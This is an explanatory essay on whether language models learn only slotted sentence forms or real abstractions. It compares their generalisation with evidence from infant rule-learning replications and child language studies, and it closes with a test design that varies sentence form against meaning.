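# Can generalising over sentence forms support general intelligence?

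## What is being asked: sentence forms and abstraction

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Programs built on these models answer questions, write computer code and hold conversations, but researchers disagree about what the models learn. Critics hold that a model learns sentence forms with slots to fill, and that it handles a new sentence by its similarity to sentences in its training data. They add that children form abstract rules and concepts without being taught. Others reply that the same training can also produce rules and concepts, or that enough sentence forms would be sufficient for intelligence anyway. The first question is therefore whether the critics' description is true of present systems. The second is whether learning of that kind could still support general intelligence.

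### How a language model learns

Training starts from a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess incurs a large penalty. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over the whole body of text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example "The best pet is a", after which the network learns to favour words such as "dog" and "cat" without being given a grammar or a list of animals.

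Counting is one way to keep the penalty low. An older kind of program, the n-gram model, counts how often each word follows the n − 1 words before it and predicts accordingly. Beckmann and Queloz describe a view they call deflationary, on which a language model does the same on a vast scale. They object that the training task determines what the network must achieve but not how. For example, the next words of a text may depend on which bridge it describes. Word counts help when the description is common, but an internal marker that responds to any description of the Golden Gate Bridge also helps when the description is rare, so training can favour such a marker.

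Developers usually train the network further, on instructions and on tasks. They typically train a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, first on selected examples of step-by-step reasoning and then with rewards for correct answers in formal fields where a program can check them (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*). The model often runs inside a harness, software that writes its prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools and tracks the state of a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats model and harness together as the agent, and extends "language model" to networks that also process images and code. Such a system's success may therefore depend partly on the harness as well as on the network's weights. It may also depend on in-context learning, in which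 a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

### What generalisation means

To generalise is to apply knowledge or skill gained from some instances to new ones. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, distinguish forming a general scheme from examples, extending a scheme to further cases, and adapting a scheme to a different setting, as people do in analogy. Mathematical theory is strongest when the new cases come from the same source as the old. Under the "probably approximately correct" framework, a learner with enough examples, and a limited class of candidate rules that includes a correct one, will with probability at least 1 − δ reach a rule whose error rate on new cases is at most ε. Ilievski and colleagues note that no such guarantee holds in general when the new cases differ in kind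 from the training examples. Most of the dispute about language models concerns such cases. Psychologists speak of near transfer when the new material resembles the old, and of far transfer when the two share only the relations among their parts.

### A ladder from copying to abstraction

In *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined increasingly careful plagiarists, and his sentences about cells illustrate the lower levels of abstraction. At the lowest level, a learner that has read "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" repeats it verbatim. At the next level, the learner substitutes words and writes "The mitochondria is the energy dynamo of the cell".

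The next level is the sentence form, the arrangement of a sentence (its word order, grammatical classes and fixed words) with slots that different words can fill. From "The X is the powerhouse of the Y" a learner can produce "The engine room is the powerhouse of the ship" without having seen that sentence. At the top level, the learner has the relation itself, in which one part of a system turns fuel into energy that the other parts can use. This relation holds for a mitochondrion in a cell and a power station serving a town, and it can be expressed in a diagram as well as in a sentence. The learner can also use it to draw conclusions that the sentence form does not contain, for instance that the other parts will stop soon after this one does, unless they have a reserve. Here, an abstraction is a rule, relation or concept that, like this one, applies whatever words, symbols or objects instantiate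 it.

Alexander's more careful plagiarist changes the whole structure of the sentence, writing "In cells, mitochondria are the energy dynamos". This may show a grasp of the idea, but a learner could also do it by knowing two sentence forms and swapping one for the other, so a single good paraphrase is weak evidence of understanding. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of imitation, a hypothetical machine now known as Blockhead that only looks up replies in a gigantic table of inputs and replies.

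When critics call language models "shallow", they mean that the models rely on patterns at a low level of abstraction. Nobody has found a natural boundary between shallow patterns and deeper ones. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, point out that if patterns at every level of abstraction count, then everything a language model does is pattern matching, and it is more useful to ask which patterns it uses. They state the strong critical claim in a form that evidence could refute, namely that surface regularities, such as which words tend to occur near each other, ultimately suffice to explain a model's behaviour. The popular name for that view, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues.

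### Slots and variables

A slot resembles a variable, the placeholder in a rule such as x + y = y + x, but much of the argument depends on how they differ. A variable takes any value of its type, including values the learner never met in training, whereas a slot is more restrictive. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) examines the form "X is the new Y". English speakers accept "Orange is the new black" and can coin "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but "Orange is the new oil" and "103 is the new 101" make little sense to them. A slot can also change the meaning of what fills it, as when the form "<time period> ago" turns "three rest stops ago" into an expression of time.

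Their larger claim is that human language itself consists of an enormous network of such forms, sensitive to frequency, similarity and context, and that strict rules are at most a limiting case. If speakers followed general rules of grammar, they would say "Explain him the problem", but they don't. If this is right, finding slotted forms in a language model is not evidence that its command of English is defective, because people rely on them too. The same linguists accept that mathematics, logic and programming languages need rules with variables. Critics must therefore show that a model has only sentence forms where the task requires a rule.

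### Two senses of "shallow"

One sense of "abstraction" concerns what a system responds to. A system deciding whether one sentence follows from another might answer yes whenever the two share most of their words. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses this trick to illustrate success without the underlying ability. The trick works on many ordinary pairs but fails on "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", which share every word although neither follows from the other.

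The other sense concerns how much computing goes into an answer. Most present language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce. According to theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf review, a transformer cannot solve many problems that need one step after another in a single pass, but writing out intermediate steps removes that limit. They also describe an experimental network that could run its internal processing for a variable number of rounds without writing out any steps. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The network favoured "jars" after a few rounds but switched to "glow sticks" after more.

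Either sense can apply without the other. Telling whether two symbols are the same takes very little computing, yet no relation is more abstract than sameness. A reasoning model could also write a thousand steps and choose each one by its surface likeness to worked solutions. Long reasoning therefore doesn't prove that a model is using abstraction, and a model that fails when it answers quickly may still be capable of it.

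### Three accounts of what a system has learned

Suppose a system handles some family of problems well. On the sentence-form account, it does so because it has stored a very large number of sentence forms, statistics about which words fill their slots, and tendencies to replace one form with another. On this account, its success on new sentences is sentence-form generalisation, which extends only to sentences similar in form to those it has learned from.

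The local-abstraction account holds that the system has a real rule but applies it only in the kind of material where it learned the rule. Such a system might sort any list of numbers in a computer program, including numbers it had never seen, but fail to order the people in a story by age. The general-abstraction account holds that the system applies the rule wherever the relation occurs.

Different accounts can be true of the same model on different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz describe a hierarchy that runs from memorised passages and word counts through rough heuristics to internal concepts and compact principles, and they argue that several levels operate side by side in the same network. They recommend asking which mechanism the network uses for a given task. This rules out many sweeping verdicts on both sides, since one model can answer a history question from memory and an arithmetic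 question by applying a general rule.

### Lacking an ability and failing to call it up

A system may also fail a test because the question did not elicit an ability it has. Linguists draw a related distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely actual behaviour comes to that standard. They give three reasons why performance may fall short of competence.

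One reason is that the task may also demand another skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested in two ways whether models track agreement between subject and verb. They asked the model which sentence was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave the better result, so part of the failure on the direct question came from difficulty with answering questions about grammar. A second reason is too little computation, as with the jars. A third is interference from memorised answers, which for a while caused errors in small networks that had already formed a general mechanism for a type of addition.

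Comparisons between people and language models can mislead when only the people are prepared for the task. In a study of deeply nested sentences, people did better than language models. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

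Some researchers doubt that the distinction carries over to language models. People find "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" almost impossible to follow, and linguists attribute this to limited memory because the grammar permits the sentence. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that nothing in the design or behaviour of current models suggests that more time or working memory would change how they treat such sentences. That may be true of nested sentences, but it is hard to defend as a general claim about language models, because reasoning models do better on difficult mathematics and science questions when allowed to write more steps.

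*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) concludes that an isolated failure is seldom enough to rule out an ability. But an appeal to hidden ability can be used to excuse any failure. The appeal deserves credit when someone names in advance the change that will bring the ability out, and that change reveals nothing about the answer. Even then, a general rule can be hard to tell apart from local abstraction. If a system sorts a list only after someone rewrites the request as computer code, its rule may apply only to code, or it may have a general rule that the code wording triggers. The general rule would be more likely if the system translated the request into code itself when told only to take more care.

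### What each account predicts

Five kinds of test can help decide between the accounts, and two of them need explaining. One uses nonce words, which are invented so that the learner cannot have met them before. In an example from Weissweiler and colleagues, anyone who learns that "simony" is a colour and "blurk" is a thing immediately knows what a "simony blurk" is. The other, the test of internal mechanisms, relies on causal intervention, in which researchers change an activity inside the network and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at the AI company Anthropic forced the Golden Gate Bridge marker in their model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This showed that the marker helped produce the text, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

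| Test | Sentence forms | Local abstraction | General abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | Accuracy falls as the wording departs from common forms; familiar paraphrases survive | Accuracy holds while the question still belongs to familiar material | Accuracy holds for every wording that keeps the meaning clear |
| A known rule in new material | Failure, unless the new material resembles the old in form | Success with any items in the original material, failure outside it | Success in both, apart from slips due to extra difficulty |
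| Nonce words | Success where the surrounding form shows how to use the word; failure where only its stated meaning helps | Success with invented words inside the familiar material | Success wherever the definition gives enough information |
| Internal mechanisms | Many separate mechanisms, each tied to particular words and arrangements | One mechanism for the rule within one kind of material, others or none elsewhere | A shared mechanism; changing it alters answers in all materials alike |
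| Unfamiliar tasks | Near transfer only | Success where the task breaks down into familiar kinds of material | Far transfer, from instructions or a few examples |

Success with invented words does not by itself refute the sentence-form account. A learner with the form "a <colour> <thing>" can produce "a simony blurk" by filling two slots, so invented words rule out only memory for particular word sequences. Contamination threatens every row that relies on behaviour, because a system may succeed by recall if its training data contain the test items or close copies of them. The predictions also describe each account in its pure form. A defender of the sentence-form account can always suppose that the learner has more forms, but this becomes less plausible as the test material moves further from anything people have written.

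### Where the dispute came from

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs. A machine learning researcher told Alexander that it was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. Alexander replied that people do the same (SSC Podcast, 2019). GPT-2 had reduced many fantasy battle scenes to the concept of such a scene and built a new one from it. He thought human writers also blend their experience, only more finely. On this view, the levels of abstraction are continuous, and more computing power lets a system reach higher ones.

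The psychologist Gary Marcus took the opposite side a year later, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable parameters and had learned from 40 gigabytes of text. Given "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it continued with "Greek". Marcus then tried five smaller places, and the model gave the expected language for only one. It continued with "Creole" for Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg. When he described two trophies on a table and then added another, the model gave the total as five. It scored about 20.6 per cent on his pilot benchmark. Marcus concluded that "prediction does not equal understanding" and compared GPT-2 with ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked almost entirely by matching keywords.

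The trophy example is stronger evidence than the language example. A person from Cleveland might well mention speaking fluent Spanish, since fluent English would go without saying, yet this was one of the answers Marcus counted against the model. His examples drew on his older theory that thought requires rules with variables. Alexander later described the debate as a cycle in which critics name tasks they say need true intelligence, a bigger model performs them, and the critics find new ones. Marcus quoted and disputed that description in *What does it mean when an AI fails*.

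By 2021 the subject was GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. In a written discussion that autumn, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist known for his warnings about advanced AI, how far GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" abilities counted against Yudkowsky's expectations about AI development. Yudkowsky granted that they were some evidence for people who had expected more from larger models, but he did not believe that simply enlarging the same design would produce a human equivalent. He used "shallow" in both senses without distinguishing them, speaking of memorised patterns and also of a system that might think ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute in place of one deep thought an hour.

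GPT-2 and GPT-3 were superseded long ago, and neither was a reasoning model. Their errors are not evidence about the systems of 2026, but people still use arguments based on those errors.

### What "general intelligence" means

Radford et al. (2019), who introduced GPT-2, contrasted "narrow experts" with "competent generalists". They aimed for breadth, meaning a system that performs many tasks without a separate set of labelled examples for each. When Ngo asked what people at the tenth percentile of intelligence could clearly do that GPT-3 could not, Yudkowsky suggested inventing a handaxe when nobody had ever seen one, though he did not insist that people at that level would manage it. Other definitions emphasise how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill, or whether it can do a person's job from beginning to end. A system can meet one of these standards and miss another,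 so some disagreements about whether general intelligence has been achieved are partly about what the term means.

A workable definition takes something from each: general intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a competent person, including tasks for which nobody specifically prepared the system, and with modest new instruction or experience. This definition places no condition on the mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf observe that a network with its own general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way. Requiring the kind of abstraction that children show would settle by stipulation whether generalising over sentence forms could ever be enough.

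## What young children abstract, and how automatically

The critics' contrast between language models and children sets a useful standard only if children form abstract rules without being taught. The best-known experiment cited as evidence for this has recently failed to replicate. Other evidence has held up better, though most of it concerns children aged two or older.

"Automatically" can mean at least three things, and learning can be automatic in one sense but not another. It can mean without instruction, so nobody states the rule to the child or explains what to look for. It can mean without reward, so nothing pleasant depends on giving the right answer. It can also mean from few examples, so a handful of cases or a few minutes of exposure are enough. Nobody teaches a four-year-old how English forms plurals, for example, but by that age the child has heard a great many of them. A language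 model's initial training also involves no instruction or human reward, so it probably differs from children's learning most in the number of examples.

### An experiment with syllables

A famous infant experiment supports Marcus's theory that thought requires rules with variables. In the experiment, published in 1999, he and three colleagues played 7-month-olds three-syllable "sentences" from an invented language. Some infants heard the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". These patterns are more demanding than an ordinary sentence form such as "a <colour> <thing>", which limits what can go into each slot but doesn't require two slots to have the same filler. An infant who recognises ABA in completely new syllables must be responding to the fact that the first and third syllables match.

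Sixteen infants took part in the first experiment. Each sat on a parent's lap in a booth for about two minutes while a speech synthesiser played 16 sentences three times each. The parent listened to music on headphones so as not to influence the child. In the test that followed, every syllable was new. A light flashed on one side of the booth, and when the infant turned towards it, a speaker behind it repeated a test sentence such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe". The sentence stopped when the infant had looked away for two seconds or when 15 seconds had passed. The researchers measured interest by how long the infant looked at the light.

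The infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the sentence had a new pattern and 6.3 seconds when it had the familiar one. Fifteen of the 16 showed this preference. Marcus and his colleagues inferred that the infants had learned the familiar pattern and found the other more interesting because it was new.

They then ran two more experiments, with 16 infants in each, to exclude simpler explanations. Some sentences in the first experiment happened to share a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants (voiced ones, such as "g", make the vocal cords vibrate), which infants could have learned instead of the rule. The second experiment removed that clue, and 15 of 16 infants still looked longer at the new pattern, for 7.35 seconds against 5.6. The infants might also have noticed only whether a syllable came twice in a row, which happens in ABB but not in ABA. The third experiment therefore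 compared AAB with ABB, which both repeat a syllable in this way, and all 16 infants preferred the new pattern.

The infants could not have produced these results by counting which syllable follows which, because none of the test syllables had occurred before. The researchers also ran simulations with a simple recurrent network, a small neural network then popular as a model of language learning. It too failed to tell the patterns apart, because it learned about each word separately. The researchers concluded that infants have one mechanism for statistics and another that manipulates variables.

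McClelland and Plaut, two psychologists who worked on neural networks, replied that the findings had no real bearing on whether infants learn abstract rules, because a statistical learner might produce the same data. For example, an infant's hearing might register whether each syllable matches the one just before it. It would then encode "ga ti ti" as "different, same", and statistics about "different" and "same" would carry over to any new syllables. But such a learner already detects sameness between arbitrary sounds, so the objection moves the abstraction to an earlier stage of processing without removing it.

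If the result is real, it meets all three conditions for automatic learning. Nobody told the infants what to listen for, neither pattern brought a reward, and they heard only 48 sentences.

### What happened when others repeated it

Over the next two decades, researchers tried the same kind of task with other sounds, with pictures and with infants of other ages. In *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019) combined 63 experiments on a total of 1,318 infants. They measured each effect by Hedges' g, the difference between two average looking times divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The average effect was 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.40. This is much smaller than the effects in the three original experiments, which *ManyBabies 3*, a plan by Visser, Geambașu and colleagues for a later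 replication, gives as 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19. Results also varied across the 63 experiments far more than chance would explain.

Part of the variation was related to how meaningful the material was to infants, who did better with speech, faces and pictures of animals than with tones or geometric shapes. In one experiment in the analysis, 7-month-olds learned a rule from tones only after the experimenters had presented tones as a way of communicating. Speech had no clear advantage once Rabagliati and colleagues took meaningfulness into account.

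They also asked whether the whole effect could be an illusion caused by journals publishing only successes. If there were no effect, the statistically significant p-values in the literature would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Instead they clustered near zero, as they would if the effect were real. This is decent evidence that some of the experiments detected something, but the average of 0.25 could still be too high, because leaving out unpublished failures would inflate it. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, point to one such failure, mentioned in a footnote to a 2006 study by LouAnn Gerken. Her pilot work with 7-month-olds had not reproduced the original result, and her published study used 9-month-olds.

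Geambașu and colleagues then published the first close replication of the original study. They obtained the 1999 recordings, followed the procedure of the second experiment and tested 96 infants of about seven months in four Dutch laboratories. On average, the infants looked for 6.52 seconds at the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds at the new one.

The team also computed a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The data were 3.08 times as probable if the pattern made no difference as if it did. This just meets the conventional threshold of 3 for moderate evidence, and a more complex version of the analysis gave 1.70. The range of plausible values for the difference is more informative. The estimate was 0.08 seconds, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.69 to 0.84. The original difference of 1.75 seconds is far outside that interval, but an effect of the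 average size in the meta-analysis, which would be about 0.6 seconds with these infants, is inside it. The Dutch study is therefore strong evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a small one.

It also had technical faults. The 17 infants in Nijmegen heard the test sentences in a fixed order, and the equipment in Leiden lost the last three trials of ten infants. These faults are unlikely to have hidden an effect as large as the original, since none of the four laboratories found a difference close to that size, and in two the infants looked slightly longer at the familiar pattern.

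Geambașu and colleagues suggest that the sounds may have been the problem. The synthesiser produced English syllables, and most of the infants were growing up with Dutch. Two minutes may not have been long enough for them to get used to the strange sounds and attend to the pattern. Claartje Levelt, the project's senior researcher, told Medical Xpress (2022) that a larger replication would use different syllables for this reason.

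That replication was the third project of ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same study together. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025) tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, using the patterns ABA and ABB. They made new syllables meant to sound natural in many languages, and the laboratories used three different procedures to measure where infants looked. They submitted their plan for review as a registered report before collecting data, which limits their freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The results are so far available as a preprint.

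They found no significant difference between the patterns, and their Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that there was none. Age, procedure and growing up with more than one language made no detectable difference. Taken separately, 30 of the 31 samples gave no evidence of rule learning. In a group of this size, an effect of 0.25 would be roughly five times the expected sampling error, so chance is unlikely to explain its absence. *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* followed 86 of these infants for another six months, until they were between 11 and 18 months old, and again found no evidence that they had learned the rule.

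### What a missing preference can show

Looking time is an indirect measure, so a null result can't prove that infants are unable to learn the rule. An infant may learn a pattern and then find the old and new patterns equally interesting. Or some infants may prefer the new pattern and others the familiar one, so that their preferences cancel out in the average. This is a realistic worry because Gerken's 9-month-olds looked longer at the familiar pattern, while Marcus and his colleagues had found that infants looked longer at the new one. According to the plan for *ManyBabies 5*, a project on what determines such preferences, researchers understand this poorly.

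Still, the two tendencies would have to balance almost perfectly across ages, procedures and 30 laboratories. The defence also makes the older positive results less convincing, because if nobody can predict which way infants will look, researchers can take a preference in either direction as evidence of learning.

Another defence is that the stimuli may have been at fault. *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4 (2024)*, a blog post by an infant researcher, discusses a similar failure, in which about 1,000 babies showed no preference for a helpful character over an unhelpful one. The post argues that even a very large study may use a single, bad set of stimuli, and that the original finding could be true even if nobody knows how to produce it reliably. This argument is somewhat weaker for the syllable rule, because two sets of stimuli have now failed, including the original recordings. Saying that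 infants need meaningful material is not enough either, since Rabagliati and colleagues counted spoken syllables as meaningful.

The large number of positive results from related tasks is the best reason to keep an open mind. *The roles of item repetition and position in infants' abstract rule learning* (Schonberg, Marcus and Johnson, 2018) lists several dozen. In its own experiments, infants had to recognise a repetition in four-item sequences made of new items. Forty 14-month-olds succeeded and forty 11-month-olds failed. In earlier work with coloured shapes, 8-month-olds learned ABB when the alternative was ABA but failed on every other comparison. If these results are sound, infants learn particular patterns in particular positions and only later become more flexible, which is closer to local than to general abstraction. But most of these studies used small groups and the same kind of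 measure that failed in the large replications.

Studies of newborns measure brain responses instead of looking time. *The newborn brain is sensitive to the communicative function of language* reports that areas at the front of the newborn brain respond more strongly to sequences like "mu-be-be" than to sequences like "mu-be-ga". *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Repetition Enhancement and Suppression Effects in the Newborn Brain* reports that the original study used 140 different sequences built from 20 syllables, so the newborns were not just reacting to one familiar sound. However, they did not distinguish ABA sequences from sequences with no repetition. The simplest reading is that the newborn brain detects immediate repetition. The experiments tested whether newborns could tell two kinds of sequence apart, but not whether they could learn one pattern and then apply it to new syllables.

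It is reasonable to conclude that infants are sensitive to repetition, and that nobody has yet reliably shown that 7-month-olds learn an algebraic rule from two minutes of speech. This experiment is not a sound basis for arguing that language models lack an ability that every infant has.

### New words and new sentences

The evidence is stronger for children who can speak and understand sentences. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children of about four to seven a drawing of an invented creature and told them it was a "wug". She then showed them two and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two ...". Most of the children said "wugs". Berko hadn't taught them plurals beforehand, though they already had years of experience with English.

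Berko's test shows less about rules than people sometimes claim, because a child could form the plural by filling the slot in "two <noun>s", as with "a simony blurk". The child does have to choose the right ending, which sounds like "z" after "wug" and like "s" after "cat", and so needs some knowledge of classes of sounds. That knowledge was incomplete, since far fewer children could form the plural of "tass", another invented noun, although most of them knew "glasses". They had evidently learned the common endings as a general pattern but still treated the rarer ending in "glasses" partly as a property of words they knew.

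Children's mistakes can also show what they have abstracted. The linguist Melissa Bowerman recorded a child saying "you can't happy me", meaning that the listener could not make the child happy. Many English verbs can describe either a change or someone causing it, as in "the door opened" and "she opened the door". The child extended this pattern to "happy", an adjective that adults never use this way. The child could not have produced the sentence by imitation, or by cautiously using each word only where similar words had been heard. The child must have connected the form with a meaning, roughly that one person causes a change in another.

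Comprehension studies give evidence from younger children. In a 1990 study by Letitia Naigles, two-year-olds watched a duck push a rabbit into a squat while both animals waved an arm. Some heard "The duck is gorping the bunny" and others heard "The duck and the bunny are gorping". When the two actions then appeared on separate screens and a voice asked the children to find "gorping", those who had heard the first sentence tended to look at the pushing. After only a brief introduction to the verb, they had used the arrangement of the sentence to work out what kind of action it described. This experiment also relies on where children look, but it is easier to interpret than the syllable task because the children are asked to find something specific and the prediction states which screen they should favour.

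Researchers explain such findings in two main ways, which Jian and Manning (2026) call abstraction-first and exemplar-first in *Humans and transformer LMs*. In abstraction-first accounts, children have an early bias towards general properties of language, such as the link between a noun's position in a sentence and its role in the event. They use this knowledge to learn individual verbs. The "gorping" and "happy me" findings both fit this view well.

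On exemplar-first accounts, children start by storing pieces of language they have heard, then gradually form general patterns by comparing them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello is the best-known defender of this view. He found that young children often use a verb only with the nouns they have heard with it, and other researchers have found that children often use a verb only in the sentence structures they have heard it in. A toddler may use one verb in several kinds of sentence but a similar verb in only one. Even word order seems to take children a long time to master. If Tomasello is right, a two-year-old's grammar consists largely of sentence forms with narrow slots, which is very close to what critics say about language models.

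Much of the support for early abstraction comes from what children understand, while Tomasello's evidence comes mainly from what they say. Speaking is harder, since the child has to find the words and put them in order, so a toddler may have an abstraction that is strong enough to guide where she looks but too weak to produce a new sentence. A child who uses a verb in only one kind of sentence may also have the abstraction, because adults repeat themselves a great deal too, and a small sample of anyone's speech will contain many such verbs. But success with one or two very common sentence types does not show that a child has a general grammar. By the time children make mistakes like "happy me", they clearly generalise beyond what they have heard. It remains unclear how early this begins and whether stored examples come first.

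Defenders of early abstraction have often assumed that the categories are innate. Jian and Manning tested whether that assumption is necessary using GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the 2019 model. At about 450 points during its training, they examined the words it predicted after verbs of giving, such as "sell", and verbs of motion, such as "walk". Differences between the two groups appeared 50 training steps before differences between verbs within a group. For another pair of verb groups, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. In a program that only counted neighbouring words, differences between individual verbs appeared first. So a learner can acquire broad classes early without having them built in. Children may not learn the same way, and GPT-2 was trained on far more words than a child hears. Experiments with child-sized training data address that difference directly.

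### Reasoning about relations

Grammar is a special case, because children get so much practice at it. Critics usually also have in mind the ability to see that two situations share a relation even when the things in them differ. The simplest such relation is sameness. *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* reviews experiments in which infants as young as three months came to treat pairs of identical things as alike, even when the things were new. Infants between 6 and 18 months can also learn to expect an event whenever two identical items appear. This second kind of experiment uses dozens of training trials and rewards the right expectation with something to watch, so it does not show learning without reward.

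Children seem to find difference harder than sameness. In several of the experiments that Schonberg and colleagues list, infants of 7 and 12 months learned what followed a pair of identical items but not what followed a pair of different ones. Infants with the adult concept would be expected to learn both, since for adults "different" means "not the same". Infants may instead detect matches without having a separate idea of a relation that can hold or fail to hold. Children don't learn to use the words "same" and "different" for pairs until their fourth year.

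A more demanding test is relational matching. The child sees a pair, say two identical cups, and has to choose between two identical shoes and two different objects. The correct choice matches the sample only in the relation between its objects. Toddlers of 18 to 30 months in the United States pass a version in which the relation between two blocks determines whether a toy switches on. By about age three, American children do worse, according to *Relational Reasoning Across Cultures*. Researchers who studied the decline think the older children still have the concept but fail to apply it, perhaps because they have become more interested in the objects themselves. Toddlers in China also succeed early, but they master "same" first and "different" only between 30 and 36 months. How this ability develops therefore depends partly on where a child grows up.

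Later in the preschool years, children can apply these relations to categories, but they may need help from language and teaching. Zhu (2025), in *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, tested 192 American children with pairs of the same kind or of different kinds, such as two dogs or a dog and a shoe. Four-year-olds failed without help. When the experimenter named the objects with nouns during training, 4- and 5-year-olds succeeded, but 3-year-olds still did not. Nouns also helped with invented kinds of object, while adjectives did not, which suggests that the nouns drew attention to what kind of thing each object was.

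Children also succeed early at analogies, but their success depends on the content. Around 1990 Usha Goswami and Ann Brown gave children picture problems such as "playdough is to cut playdough as an apple is to what?". Many three- and four-year-olds chose the cut apple over pictures of a bruised apple or cut bread. They did well because they already understood cutting. When the relation is unfamiliar, or there are several relations to keep in mind, children of that age more often choose something merely associated with the last item, such as another fruit. Researchers who compare children with language models on letter-string analogies have to account for this habit, since both may rely on association when a problem is hard.

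This pattern has two possible explanations. Young children may have a general ability to compare relations and lack only the knowledge and working memory to use it, so practice and familiar content bring it out. Or they may first learn each relation in the situations where they meet it, and compare relations more freely as they get older. The success with cut apples fits both explanations because the children knew the content. Under either one, a three-year-old who fails an unfamiliar analogy may still be able to reason about relations.

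### Which abstractions can serve as a standard

| Abstraction | Age | How automatic | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an immediately repeated syllable | Newborns | No instruction or reward; many varied sequences | Well supported as detection, untested as a learned rule |
| Sameness of two things | From about 3 months | No instruction; some tasks reward the right expectation | Supported, mostly by small studies; the form of the concept is disputed |
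| ABA or ABB applied to new syllables | 7 months | Would need no instruction or reward, and two minutes of speech | Disputed; two large replications found no effect |
| Using sentence structure to understand a new verb | About 2 | No instruction or reward; few uses of the verb, but two years of hearing the language | Well supported for common structures; how general it is remains disputed |
| Plural endings on invented nouns | 4 to 7 | No teaching of the rule; years of examples | Well supported, with gaps for rarer endings |
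| Analogies with familiar relations | 3 to 4 | A short explanation of the task; much prior experience | Supported for familiar content |
| Matching pairs of objects by "same kind" | 4 to 5 | Needs training with nouns | Supported when children get this help |

The strongest cases of abstraction come from children who have already had years of experience with language and the world. Even so, these children have heard far less language than AI systems are trained on, and a two-year-old who works out what "gorping" means from one kind of sentence sets a demanding standard. A system can meet that standard in some areas and miss it in others, as children do.

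## Testing the same meaning in a different sentence form

Sentence structure helps two-year-olds work out the meaning of a made-up verb such as "gorping". It is also a useful clue for language models, and relying on it is a fault only when it overrides what the words mean. Researchers can test for this by expressing the same meaning in different sentence forms and different meanings in the same form.

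### Four cells

Suppose a model reads one sentence about a payment and has to name who received the money. A tester starts with "The nurse paid the baker" and changes the meaning, the form, or both.

| | Familiar form | Unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | "The nurse paid the baker" (answer: baker) | "It was the baker that the nurse paid" (baker) |
| Meaning changed | "The baker paid the nurse" (nurse) | "It was the nurse that the baker paid" (nurse) |

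A learner that always names the second person mentioned is correct only in the left column. A learner that has memorised "baker" is correct only in the top row. A learner that works out who paid whom gets all four answers right, but so does one with a separate trick for each form. The unfamiliar form should therefore be one that the training data are unlikely to have covered.

With many such sets, the tester calculates the accuracy in each cell. The effect of form is the difference in accuracy when meaning is held constant:

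effect of form = accuracy in the familiar form − accuracy in the unfamiliar form.

The value should be near zero if the model abstracts generally and large if it relies on sentence forms. Subtracting one row from the other gives the effect of meaning in the same way. Some researchers replace the changed-meaning sentences with nonsense that has no right answer, and count how often the model still gives the original answer. In this version, a high figure in those cells is bad because it suggests that the model's answers don't depend on meaning.

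### What else can lower the score

Sentences in an unfamiliar form are often longer. "It was the baker that the nurse paid" has eight words and "The nurse paid the baker" has five, so a fair comparison includes a familiar sentence padded to the same length, such as "As everyone knew, the nurse paid the baker". Unfamiliar forms also tend to include rare words. The tester can use the same nouns and verbs in every condition, or separately measure the effect of rare words in the familiar form. To rule out ambiguity, several readers who don't know the purpose of the test should agree on each answer.

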